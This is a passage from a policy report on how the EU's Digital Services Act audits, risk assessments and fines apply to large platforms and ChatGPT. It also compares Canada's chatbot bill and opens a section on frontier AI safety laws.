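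The German evidence only partly applies to chatbots. When a public post is removed, other people can see that it has gone, and its author can complain in public. A chatbot user may be discussing an illness or a violent partner, and nobody else notices if the company closes the account. Bill C-34 exempts private messages on social media from its duties but not conversations with chatbots, which are usually just as private. An opinion article on the bill in the Epoch Times objects to chatbot companies becoming intermediaries between users and the police. It argues that unclear duties, with penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, give companies a strong incentive to be cautious.

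Appeals can correct some mistakes. The DSA requires hosting services to give users reasons when suspending them, and online platforms must also handle complaints, with a human involved in the decision. The Canadian bill's chapter on chatbots provides for a contact person for users' concerns but no right to appeal a ban. A referral to the police is harder to appeal because telling the suspect about it could ruin an investigation, so a user reported by mistake may not find out until an officer arrives.

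The harm from a false flag depends on what the company does next. Bill C-34 would require a chatbot to break off immediately when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. If the user is a novelist, the mistake causes a minute of annoyance, so the company can act on weak evidence. It needs stronger evidence to ban the user, and stronger still to call the police.

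### Where banned users go

Kraakman, who developed the idea of gatekeepers, argued that they work only if they can prevent misconduct even when the market offers wrongdoers alternatives. AI companies have trouble meeting this condition. A banned user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or run an open-weight model on a private computer, where no company reviews the conversations.

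In its February 2026 threat report, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked for help editing a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account.

Criminals have similar options. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that hacking tools are now widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models. The report is evidence that attackers use such alternatives, but the agency did not say how many of them had lost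 accounts elsewhere.

Bans probably still stop some people, especially those who act on impulse or lack the skill to set up their own model. Organised groups lose less from a ban because they can pay for a replacement. Referring a user to the police has an advantage over a ban, because the police can still act after the user has moved to another service.

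## How does the EU make large platforms assess their own risks?

The DSA also requires the largest online services to look for harm caused by their own design, which banning users does not fix. For example, a recommendation system might spread illegal posts. Every year, each company assesses its risks, decides how to reduce them and pays an auditor to check its work. The European Commission supervises the process and can fine the company.

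The DSA calls these harms systemic risks, meaning society-wide harm from a very large service. The EU's AI Act uses the same term differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable AI models.

### Designation

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies count their own users and must publish the figure at least every six months. Under the legal text published by the Council of the EU, the Commission can also rely on other information, so a company cannot avoid the duties by withholding its user count. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. They end only if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

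### Assessing and reducing the risks

Article 34 requires the company to assess four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, as well as gender-based violence

The company must weigh how likely and how severe each risk is. It has to examine how its algorithms, content moderation, terms of use, advertising and use of data affect the risks, and how people might manipulate the service. It should also consider content that is legal but harmful, such as misleading health claims.

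The first assessment is due when the duties start, and the company must repeat it at least once a year. It must also do one before launching any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The company initially decides which features those are.

Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. It lists 11 kinds, including redesigning the service, testing algorithms and checking users' ages, but the company chooses among them. The company must also consider how its measures affect fundamental rights. For example, a chatbot that refused every political question would spread few falsehoods about elections, but it would also keep people from information they have a right to seek.

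The DSA, like China's filing test, requires a result, but it sets no number for how effective the measures must be. The Chinese test has a pass mark of 90%.

Article 41 requires the company to have a compliance department that is independent of its business side. The department's head reports directly to top management, and nobody can remove the head without top management's approval. The head may warn management about a risk but, unlike in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, has no duty to tell the regulator if management overrules the department.

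### The audit

Article 37 of the DSA requires the company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers the risk assessment and the company's other duties under the same chapter. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or sell it other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit.

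These safeguards resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat, and each company still chooses and pays its auditor. The Commission collects a yearly fee from the companies, but it uses the money to supervise them, not to pay auditors.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed audit rules. Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. They give a conclusion on each duty, then combine these into an overall opinion.

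| Result | On a single duty | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied | Every conclusion is positive |
| Positive with comments | The company complied, but the auditor comments on its benchmarks or suggests minor improvements | At least one conclusion has comments and none is negative |
| Negative | The company did not comply | At least one conclusion is negative |

One failure therefore makes the whole opinion negative, even if the company met every other duty. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion on a duty must explain why. Accountants call this a disclaimer of opinion. The rules for the overall opinion don't mention disclaimers, so read literally, they let an auditor reach no conclusion on whether the company met its duty to assess risks, comment on a minor duty and still give an overall "positive with comments".

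Auditors also don't have to test a company's algorithms unless they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. They must always test the company's internal controls, meaning the procedures it uses to keep itself compliant, and analyse information about whether it complied, including information about its algorithms.

The regulation's preamble, which explains the rules but does not bind auditors in the same way, goes further and recommends tests such as deliberate attempts to make a system fail. For chat functions based on large language models, it says auditors should look at the company's controls first and choose their tests according to how strong those controls are. An auditor impressed by a chatbot company's paperwork might therefore do little testing of the chatbot itself. Power criticised auditors for putting controls first in much the same way.

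*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct method, in which auditors spot-check samples of actual content. Samples taken before moderation show what risks arise on the service, and samples taken afterwards show what users see. For a chatbot, an auditor could compare the model's raw answers with the ones that get through its filters.

### The law or the company's own benchmarks?

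The most important ambiguity in the audit rules is which standard auditors apply. Before the audit, the company gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor must then define the audit criteria "on the basis of" that information. If the company meets its benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the preamble says the conclusion should be "positive with comments". This suggests that a company can pass by meeting a standard it set itself.

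Other provisions require judgments that an auditor cannot make from the company's benchmarks alone. Article 37 of the DSA requires auditors to assess whether the company complied with its legal obligations. Under the delegated regulation, they must also judge whether the company identified its risks appropriately and whether its measures are effective, partly by comparing the situation before and after it introduced them.

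Suppose a chatbot company decides that no more than 5% of its answers about how to vote may contain a serious error, and finds that 4% do. An auditor who applies the company's benchmark would give a positive conclusion, perhaps with a comment that 5% is too lenient. An auditor who applies the law would ask whether the company's measures are effective. If users ask 10 million such questions before an election, 400,000 of the answers will contain a serious error. If the company could easily have prevented most of these errors by showing the electoral authority's page, this second auditor could reasonably give a negative conclusion.

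The second approach fits the DSA better, because the law lets the Commission supplement the audit rules but not replace the duties that auditors check. But the first is easier for an auditor to defend, because a company's benchmark is at least definite. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that the delegated regulation recommends no standard definitions, methods or datasets, and that platforms and auditors have largely chosen their own. Without a shared measure of effectiveness, an auditor who rejects the company's benchmark has to devise another and defend it to the company, which is also the auditor's client.

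### Publication and fines

The company sends its risk assessment and audit report to the Commission and the national regulator as soon as they are complete. Under Article 42, it must publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential information from the public version, as well as anything that could weaken its security, undermine public security or harm users. The regulators still get the full text, with reasons for each removal.

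A negative audit opinion does not automatically lead to a fine. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, and it can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons. To fine the company, the Commission must make its own finding that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The auditor's opinion does not bind the Commission, so it can also fine a company that received a positive one.

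The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €1.2 billion, hundreds of times the highest fine in China's amended Cybersecurity Law. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of turnover for giving it false or incomplete information. If a company ignores a decision, the Commission can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €2.7 million in this example.

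The actual fines have been smaller. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists fines of €120 million for X in December 2025, €200 million for the shopping platform Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for its rival AliExpress in July.

The Temu case is the most relevant because the Commission fined the company for failing to properly assess the risks from illegal products. This shows that the Commission will penalise poor planning, as Coglianese and Lazer's model sometimes requires. But the fine came almost two years after Temu's designation, and the law sets no deadline. An AI company might replace its main model several times in that period.

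### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Until then, the category included only Google Search and Bing. The Commission relied on OpenAI's own count of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, which covered the six months ending in March, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September, over four times the threshold for designation.

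The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the Commission would have reached a different conclusion about a chatbot built into a social network, like Grok on X. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, notes that the platform label would have given OpenAI a liability shield.

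It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation clearly applies when a user asks for today's election news and ChatGPT searches the web, but it is uncertain whether it applies when a user confides in ChatGPT and gets a reply without a search. Stan reads the designation as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversation.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less sure. They say the decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, and compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its messaging. But Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and they see an argument for treating the chat function as one. That argument seems fairly strong, since a language model writes the answer whether or not ChatGPT has searched the web. The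 Commission has also said it will have powers to investigate "any related system" where applicable.

A narrow reading would leave out many of the conversations that worry people most, because a chatbot can discuss gun violence, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, without searching for anything.

### OpenAI's first assessment

In early December 2026, ChatGPT was already subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines, but OpenAI's extra, stricter duties had not yet begun because they start four months after the designation. The legal deadlines give roughly this timetable.

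| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| First risk assessment | Around the end of December 2026 |
| First report on content moderation | Around the end of February 2027 |
| First audit report | Around the end of December 2027 |
| Publication of the risk assessment and audit | Around the end of March 2028 |

The public may therefore wait about 15 months to read the first assessment, by which time OpenAI should have finished the second.

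That first assessment must cover all four groups of risk. The law doesn't define these risks for chatbots specifically, but OpenAI would probably have to answer questions like these about search.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Illegal content | Does ChatGPT direct people to sites selling counterfeit medicine? |
| Fundamental rights | Does its choice of sources make some news publishers hard to find? |
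| Elections and public debate | Does it give wrong voting rules more often in smaller languages? |
| Health, minors and well-being | How does it answer a teenager who searches for extreme diets? |

Vermeulen and Lemoine draw attention to the second of these, because the DSA expressly protects media pluralism and ChatGPT selects which sources to cite. They also expect the assessment to cover the model's design and training, since these affect the information people receive.

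Advertising shows how the duty to assess new features might work. OpenAI began showing ads to some European users in August 2026, before the stricter duties applied, so it did not have to assess them under Article 34 before launch, but it must now include them in its first assessment. PPC Land reports that OpenAI at first chose ads by conversation topic, general location and device type, and put off personalised ads. If it introduces personalised ads in 2027, it will have to decide whether they are likely to have a critical impact and, if so, assess them before launching them. The auditor would later check that decision.

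### Why the duty is so open-ended

Lawmakers left the duty vague rather than set fixed limits, which would have had to suit shops, search engines, pornography sites and Wikipedia. They also gave several groups ways to press for a stricter reading. Companies should consult independent experts and the people most affected. Approved researchers can request internal data. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, publishes a yearly report on common risks and good practice, and the Commission can issue guidelines.

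These groups can strengthen each other's work. Suppose researchers find that ChatGPT often gives wrong voting rules in Slovak, and the Board includes the problem in its yearly report. Under the delegated regulation, that report can give the auditor reasonable doubts, and the auditor must then run tests. The company could hardly ignore the results in the next year's risk assessment. No single group has to define "effective" correctly, as long as each can show where the company's answer falls short.

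This depends on each group doing its part. The Board's first report covered only risks that had already materialised, although the DSA also covers foreseeable ones. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises that choice and finds no clear link between the report's claims and its sources. Researchers have also had trouble getting started. By the end of 2025, Germany's regulator had received eight applications for internal data, and the applicants had withdrawn six.

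Even if everyone takes part, they may disagree about values as well as facts. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that turning the law's broad concepts into decisions requires choices about how platforms ought to be run, so it matters who makes them. The company has a considerable advantage because it writes the first draft and has the most data. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually limit how freely the company can interpret these concepts. DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s Systemic Risk Framework* reports that some participants in an expert discussion looked to the court for a clearer definition of systemic risk, since platforms had made little effort to define it.

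## What have the EU's platform audits found and missed?

Auditors reported on the largest platforms in 2024, 2025 and 2026. They found many small failures, such as late notices to users and hard-to-find contact forms. They said much less about whether companies had properly assessed their systemic risks. Most auditors declined to give an opinion where the European Commission was already investigating a company.

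### Mostly favourable opinions

The first round of audits covered 19 services. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) classes 16 of the 19 overall opinions (84%) as negative. A single failure makes the overall opinion negative, so the conclusions on single duties are more informative. Of those, 72% were positive, 17% were positive with comments and 11% were negative.

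Auditors were even gentler on Articles 34 and 35, which require companies to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert reviewed all 19 reports and found that most conclusions on these duties were positive, with or without comments. Only X (formerly Twitter) received any negative conclusions. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok each received a disclaimer of opinion because the Commission was investigating them.

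The auditors mostly checked procedures. They asked whether the company had a documented process, a measure for each risk and paperwork that met the law's formal requirements. Their recommendations were also mostly about procedure. In at least three audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, they recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch. They did not say that any particular feature should have had one. Saying so would have required them to decide what counts as a "critical impact". An auditor who took the same approach to ChatGPT would never test OpenAI's judgment about, for example, personalised ads.

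DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight platforms checked compliance with a rule on disclosing influencer advertising. The auditors interpreted the rule inconsistently and tested compliance with different degrees of rigour, but they judged all eight platforms compliant.

### Criteria copied from the law

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, by Holznagel, is the most detailed criticism of the first round. One of his main examples is EY's audit of Facebook. EY had to state the criteria it used to judge each duty. It copied the text of the law and added Meta's definitions where Meta, Facebook's owner, had defined a term. Holznagel found no place where EY gave its own interpretation of the law or explained why Meta's was inadequate.

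EY had agreed to this in advance. Its contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. This division of labour has some merit, since accountants are not judges and two firms might read a word like "promptly" differently. Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective if auditors interpreted the law. He thinks this would be an advantage, because the DSA relies on several parties to work out what its vague duties mean. Auditors who adopt the company's reading contribute nothing to that process.

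Audits can also miss a violation. Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram users' choice of this feed did not last. EY's audit did not mention the problem. EY had not asked whether the law requires the choice to last, so none of its criteria tested for that.

FTI Consulting, which audited X, did somewhat better. The DSA requires terms and conditions to be in clear language, and FTI checked this with specific readability tests and named the benchmark it used. A company that disagrees with the result can therefore see which test and benchmark to dispute.

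Holznagel also found little sign of ambitious testing. For example, EY said it inspected "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. An auditor could instead send many reports and measure how the platform handles them, as testers did under Germany's earlier social media law.

In its YouTube report, EY declined to give "any form of assurance" on how the algorithmic systems were designed, operated or monitored. It explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may carry the biases of the people who programmed them. KPMG made a similar statement about TikTok, and Deloitte about LinkedIn. Holznagel reasonably replies that these risks are reasons to test an algorithm.

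The audit rules are partly to blame. They require algorithm tests only if the auditor has reasonable doubts, and most of their detailed provisions on systemic risk concern how the company assessed that risk. Holznagel thinks researchers, journalists and whistleblowers had already given auditors of recommendation systems enough reason for doubt.

### No opinion during an investigation

EY left 14 duties out of its Facebook audit, and KPMG left six out of its TikTok audit. Both left out the main duties on systemic risk. EY argued that it could not gather enough evidence for a conclusion because the Commission might hold important evidence against the company that EY had not seen.

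The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, took the same position. It advised auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on a duty that the Commission was already investigating. Albert suspects the unstated reason is liability, because an auditor who approved a company's conduct could face legal trouble if the Commission later condemned it.

The stated reason is weak. An auditor bases its opinion on the evidence it can obtain, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that lets auditors skip a duty under investigation, and FTI audited X's risk assessment while the Commission was investigating it. The fear of liability is easier to understand, but the Commission could reduce that fear by telling auditors what it expects. The Commission had not formally addressed the practice when Albert wrote, after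 the second round of audits.

Withheld conclusions can also make a company look better. MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles* reports that Meta presented its first audit as showing over 90% full compliance, with five areas that needed adjustment. That is full compliance with 49 of 54 provisions. If the 54 leave out the 14 duties that EY reached no conclusion on at Facebook, EY confirmed full compliance with only 49 of 68, or about 72%.

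### X changes its auditor

The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023. FTI Consulting finished its audit the following August and gave negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced its risks (*Independent Audit*, 2024).

FTI saw no evidence that X had assessed the required subjects robustly. For example, X treated its policy of showing some borderline posts to fewer people only as a safeguard. FTI wanted X to consider that the policy might also create risks, because the posts stay on the platform.

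FTI also found that X's only measure of whether its controls worked was how much forbidden content users reported after its systems had missed it. FTI concluded that X could not confirm that its controls were reducing risk as intended. It recommended that X set an objective for each control and test the control against that objective, check users' ages instead of relying on the ages they declared, and label AI-generated or manipulated media.

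X accepted some of FTI's minor recommendations in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). It fixed its contact pages so that officials and users could find the right forms, and scheduled an update to its summary of terms to explain users' rights more clearly. It refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk. X said it would wait for the Commission's decision because the law was uncertain and the decision might conflict with FTI's findings.

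X had some reason to worry about redesigning its service twice. But setting an objective for a safeguard and measuring the result would probably be useful however the law is interpreted.

For the same reason, X also refused FTI's recommendation to make its public library of advertisements easier to search. The Commission fined X in December 2025, partly because the library lacked essential data and was hard to access. FTI's warning had been mild, with a conclusion of "positive with comments", but this was one of the few times an auditor warned a company about something the Commission later punished.

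By then X had replaced FTI with BDO. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties.

| BDO's treatment | Number of duties |
|---|---|
| Tested, with a favourable conclusion | 51 |
| Checked only on paper, because X reported no occurrences | 14 |
| No conclusion, because the Commission was investigating | 10 |

The ten conclusions BDO withheld included those on the three main systemic-risk duties and on the advertising library. BDO explained that it had not obtained enough documents about the reasons or criteria behind the Commission's investigation.

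The 14 duties in the middle row deserve more attention. One is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X reported that it had no occasion to apply this duty in the ten months under audit. That is hard to believe of such a large social network unless X reads "frequently" or "manifestly" very narrowly. BDO assessed the design of X's procedure without testing whether it worked, and gave a "positive with comments" conclusion.

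X's next response to its auditor, X (2025), lists ten items, compared with at least 33 that it addressed in 2024. None of the ten has a recommendation to carry out. X emphasised that BDO had withheld conclusions for a reason beyond X's control, and that X had controls in place for all the duties concerned. It also said that BDO's overall opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the investigations.

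Companies can change auditors, and some other EU rules require them to do so regularly to protect the auditor's independence. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Albert thinks X could expect BDO to withhold its opinions, because BDO belongs to the industry group that recommends doing so. X's motive is uncertain, but other auditors can see that the only firm to criticise a client's risk management lost that client. Auditors in Gujarat had a similar incentive not to criticise clients before the trial there stopped factories from choosing their own auditors.

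### How auditors tested algorithms

The public reports describe the auditors' methods, so researchers can compare them. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined four first-round reports, totaling about 180 pages. EY wrote the reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG wrote the one on TikTok. Two of the researchers read each report in full, then the team compared how the auditors had checked three duties that depend on algorithms.

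| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service recommends content | EY compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | EY checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | KPMG could not obtain enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | EY stated that the service sorted minors from adults reasonably accurately, but gave no method or figures | EY accepted the age that users declared | KPMG gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, so its report leaves age detection unexamined |
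| Target no ads with sensitive personal data | EY checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | EY relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | KPMG tested that the system blocked forbidden keywords |

Two platforms could therefore pass an audit of the same duty after different checks. On the first duty, EY checked whether the setting changed YouTube's recommendations, but on Facebook it checked only that the menu worked, so a setting that changed almost nothing could have passed. On sensitive data, a keyword filter cannot detect an advertiser who targets the same people through their behaviour.

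Solarova and colleagues also noticed that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where the firm admitted its evidence was limited, while EY gave YouTube positive conclusions without publishing supporting figures. With only four reports, this could be a coincidence. If it is a general pattern, cautious auditors make their clients look worse than overconfident auditors do.

They consider timing the most fundamental problem. Financial auditors developed these methods for systems that change little between visits, but a recommendation system keeps learning from its users and the company keeps altering it. An inspection in March may therefore reveal little about how the system behaves in June. The same problem will arise with ChatGPT, because OpenAI can replace the model during the period under audit.

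The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, without any confidential annexes, and could not confirm that the auditors did what they described. EY may have had accuracy figures for YouTube that it did not publish.

They propose simulating users. To check the ban on profiling minors for ads, a tester could create two groups of accounts that differ only in age, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. Every account would show an interest in a subject such as gaming and use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The tester would then count the ads related to that interest.

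Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform was profiling minors if the minors' accounts did not see significantly fewer such ads than the adults' accounts. That rule needs adjusting, because a test with too few accounts could miss a real difference. They acknowledge that simulated users behave less naturally than real ones and that other researchers have had trouble repeating such tests. Even so, the method measures what the algorithm does, and outsiders can use it without the company's permission or funding.

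### Fewer negative conclusions in 2025

The second round, published in late 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG's comparison shows some improvement.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Part of this improvement is probably real, since companies had a year to write missing policies and fix forms. But KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in the audits looking effective. Its percentages also leave out every duty on which an auditor reached no conclusion. When BDO reached no conclusion on X's risk assessment, a negative conclusion from 2024 dropped out of the count.

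Overall opinions also became harder to compare. BDO gave X a negative opinion only because it could not judge ten duties. EY faced much the same problem with Facebook and Instagram but gave no overall opinion. Two of the services due for a first audit, Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published an audit by December 2025.

Auditors were much stricter about some duties than others. The table gives their second-round conclusions on three of them.

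| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to the content they reported, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors fault companies more for how they send notices than for how they manage risks to elections or children's health, probably because a late notice is easy to spot and there is no agreed way to measure a systemic risk. Michael Power's account of auditing predicts that auditors will be strictest about what they can check. Companies may actually be worse at sending notices than at managing these risks, but this is less likely.

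The results on recommendation systems are also puzzling. In 2024, 13% to 25% of auditors' conclusions on the duties to explain these systems and give users a choice were negative, depending on the duty. In 2025 none were negative, although auditors commented that many services still said too little about how they weigh the factors behind their recommendations.

### Generative AI in the third round

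Auditors had more to check in the third round. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists the additions, including detailed rules on giving researchers data and, for companies that had signed it, a code of conduct on disinformation. The Commission had also issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors a standard that the audited company did not write.

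Companies began publishing the new reports in late November 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the first ones on 1 December, when some were still missing. Most companies now compared their protection of children with the Commission's guidelines. Snapchat added two risks to its assessment: children under 13 accessing the service and criminals recruiting children there.

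Even with the guidelines in place, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Critics had asked auditors to make this kind of judgment, but the finding did not change the product.

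In 2025, most companies' risk assessments called generative AI an emerging threat, while in 2026 they considered its effect on many kinds of harm. Google added the risks that people would turn to AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm and that they would form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress wrote that AI had made fake product reviews harder to detect. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but these figures do not measure how many it missed.

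X's assessment acknowledged that AI makes sexual images of people without their consent cheaper to produce, but mostly treated these images as something people make elsewhere and bring to X. Yet the Commission was investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had produced such images. An auditor could approve this assessment only by checking whether X had considered AI-generated images and not asking which risks come from the service's own design.

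These assessments still have some value. In *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, Bernard (2025) calls them rare documents in which technology companies publicly confront the risks their platforms may pose. But the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties group, reviewed the assessments from 2023 to 2025 for EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) and concluded that they were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability in their current form.

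### What the Commission found at Meta and TikTok

One way to check the auditors' work is to compare it with the Commission's own investigations. Most of its findings against Meta and TikTok are still preliminary, so the companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides.

The sharpest contrast is in scam advertising. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had appeared on users' screens billions of times in the EU. Typical ads used AI to impersonate a public figure who had supposedly profited from an investment. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the risk was, or studied tactics that scammers used repeatedly. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained "largely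 unchanged" over the company's first four annual assessments.

A yearly audit should catch a problem like this, because the auditor can compare one year's assessment with the next. But EY gave no conclusion on Facebook's risk assessment or mitigation in the first round because the Commission had opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024. EY probably withheld a conclusion again in the second round, when investigations were the main reason for the missing conclusions on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach even a preliminary finding. During at least part of that time, neither the auditor nor the regulator told the public whether Meta was managing the risk adequately.

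Before the finding, Meta had published figures in its own defence in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. These figures don't show how many scam ads Meta missed, or how many people saw the removed ads before they came down. A study for Austria's regulator, summarised in MLex's *Scam ads on Meta platforms pose systemic risk, Austrian regulatory study says* (2026), identified more than 634,000 fraudulent or problematic ads on Meta's platforms within three months.

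The Commission has also made a preliminary finding that Meta's measures to keep under-age users off Facebook and Instagram are inadequate, according to The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law*. Meta had earlier said that it combines the age users declare with AI that looks for signs of a false one, and that it had stopped 96% of teenagers who tried to change their age on Instagram from under 18 to over 18. That figure leaves out anyone who lied when they first signed up. EY had accepted users' declared age as sufficient for the ban on profiling minors for ads, and gave no conclusion on Facebook's broader duty to protect minors.

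The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok gave researchers too little access to public data, and that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and appealing decisions were inadequate, as Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes. The auditors had skipped the data-access duty for Facebook and TikTok, and several of Facebook's duties on reporting and appeals.

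In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm from addictive design features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. TikTok rejected the finding. KPMG had given no conclusion on TikTok's risk assessment in 2024.

All four services whose auditors disclaimed an opinion on systemic risk in the first round have since faced a preliminary finding from the Commission or, in AliExpress's case, a fine. This is partly to be expected, because the Commission investigates companies it already suspects, and it does not prove that an auditor would have found the same faults.

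### What the process revealed and changed

The audits did reveal some useful facts, such as how Facebook interprets several vague words in the law. If users complain about a decision, Facebook counts a reply within 72 hours as timely. It considers a user to post illegal content "frequently" after seven violations in a year, and the penalty then starts with a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. Outsiders can dispute the seven-violation threshold now that it is public.

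Auditors also found weaknesses in how platforms police their users. Some platforms were slow to report suspected threats to life, or searched for too few keywords to detect them. Others lacked the technology to track repeat offenders. The share of negative conclusions on reporting suspected crimes fell from 15% to 5% between the first two rounds of audits, so some companies may have improved. However, KPMG found little evidence about whether such fixes last.

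The product changes that can be traced to audits are mostly small, like X's contact forms. Larger changes followed action by the Commission. TikTok withdrew an EU programme that rewarded people for using its TikTok Lite app. It had launched the programme without the required risk assessment. TikTok later made binding commitments to improve its public ad library, another subject KPMG had skipped.

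Outside complainants also had an effect. The DSA lets national regulators appoint trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports platforms must handle first. SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) describes the work of one of them, the Lithuanian group Debunk.org. After its reports in 2025, Meta took down 26,255 Facebook pages linked to fraud, illegal gambling and impersonation of public authorities. Debunk.org estimates that these pages had run about 5.9 million ads. The page removals alone are a more concrete result than any auditor achieved on scam advertising.

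After the fine, X agreed to make its advertising library easier to search, much as FTI had recommended in 2024, and to give researchers better access to public data. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan* adds that an independent auditor will check the changes and that X must fully carry out any recommendations that result, whereas it could refuse FTI's.

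## How do frontier AI laws bind developers to their own safety documents?

The DSA covers ChatGPT because people use it to search the web. Newer laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU cover the models themselves. Each relies on the safety framework, a document that AI developers were writing before any law required it. The American laws make the framework binding but leave most of its content to the developer. The EU also imposes a separate duty to reduce the risks and lets a regulator test the models.

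### From Seoul to Sacramento

In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to publish frameworks setting out when a model's risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. No authority could enforce these promises. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories and places the commitments among the lightest of the nine.

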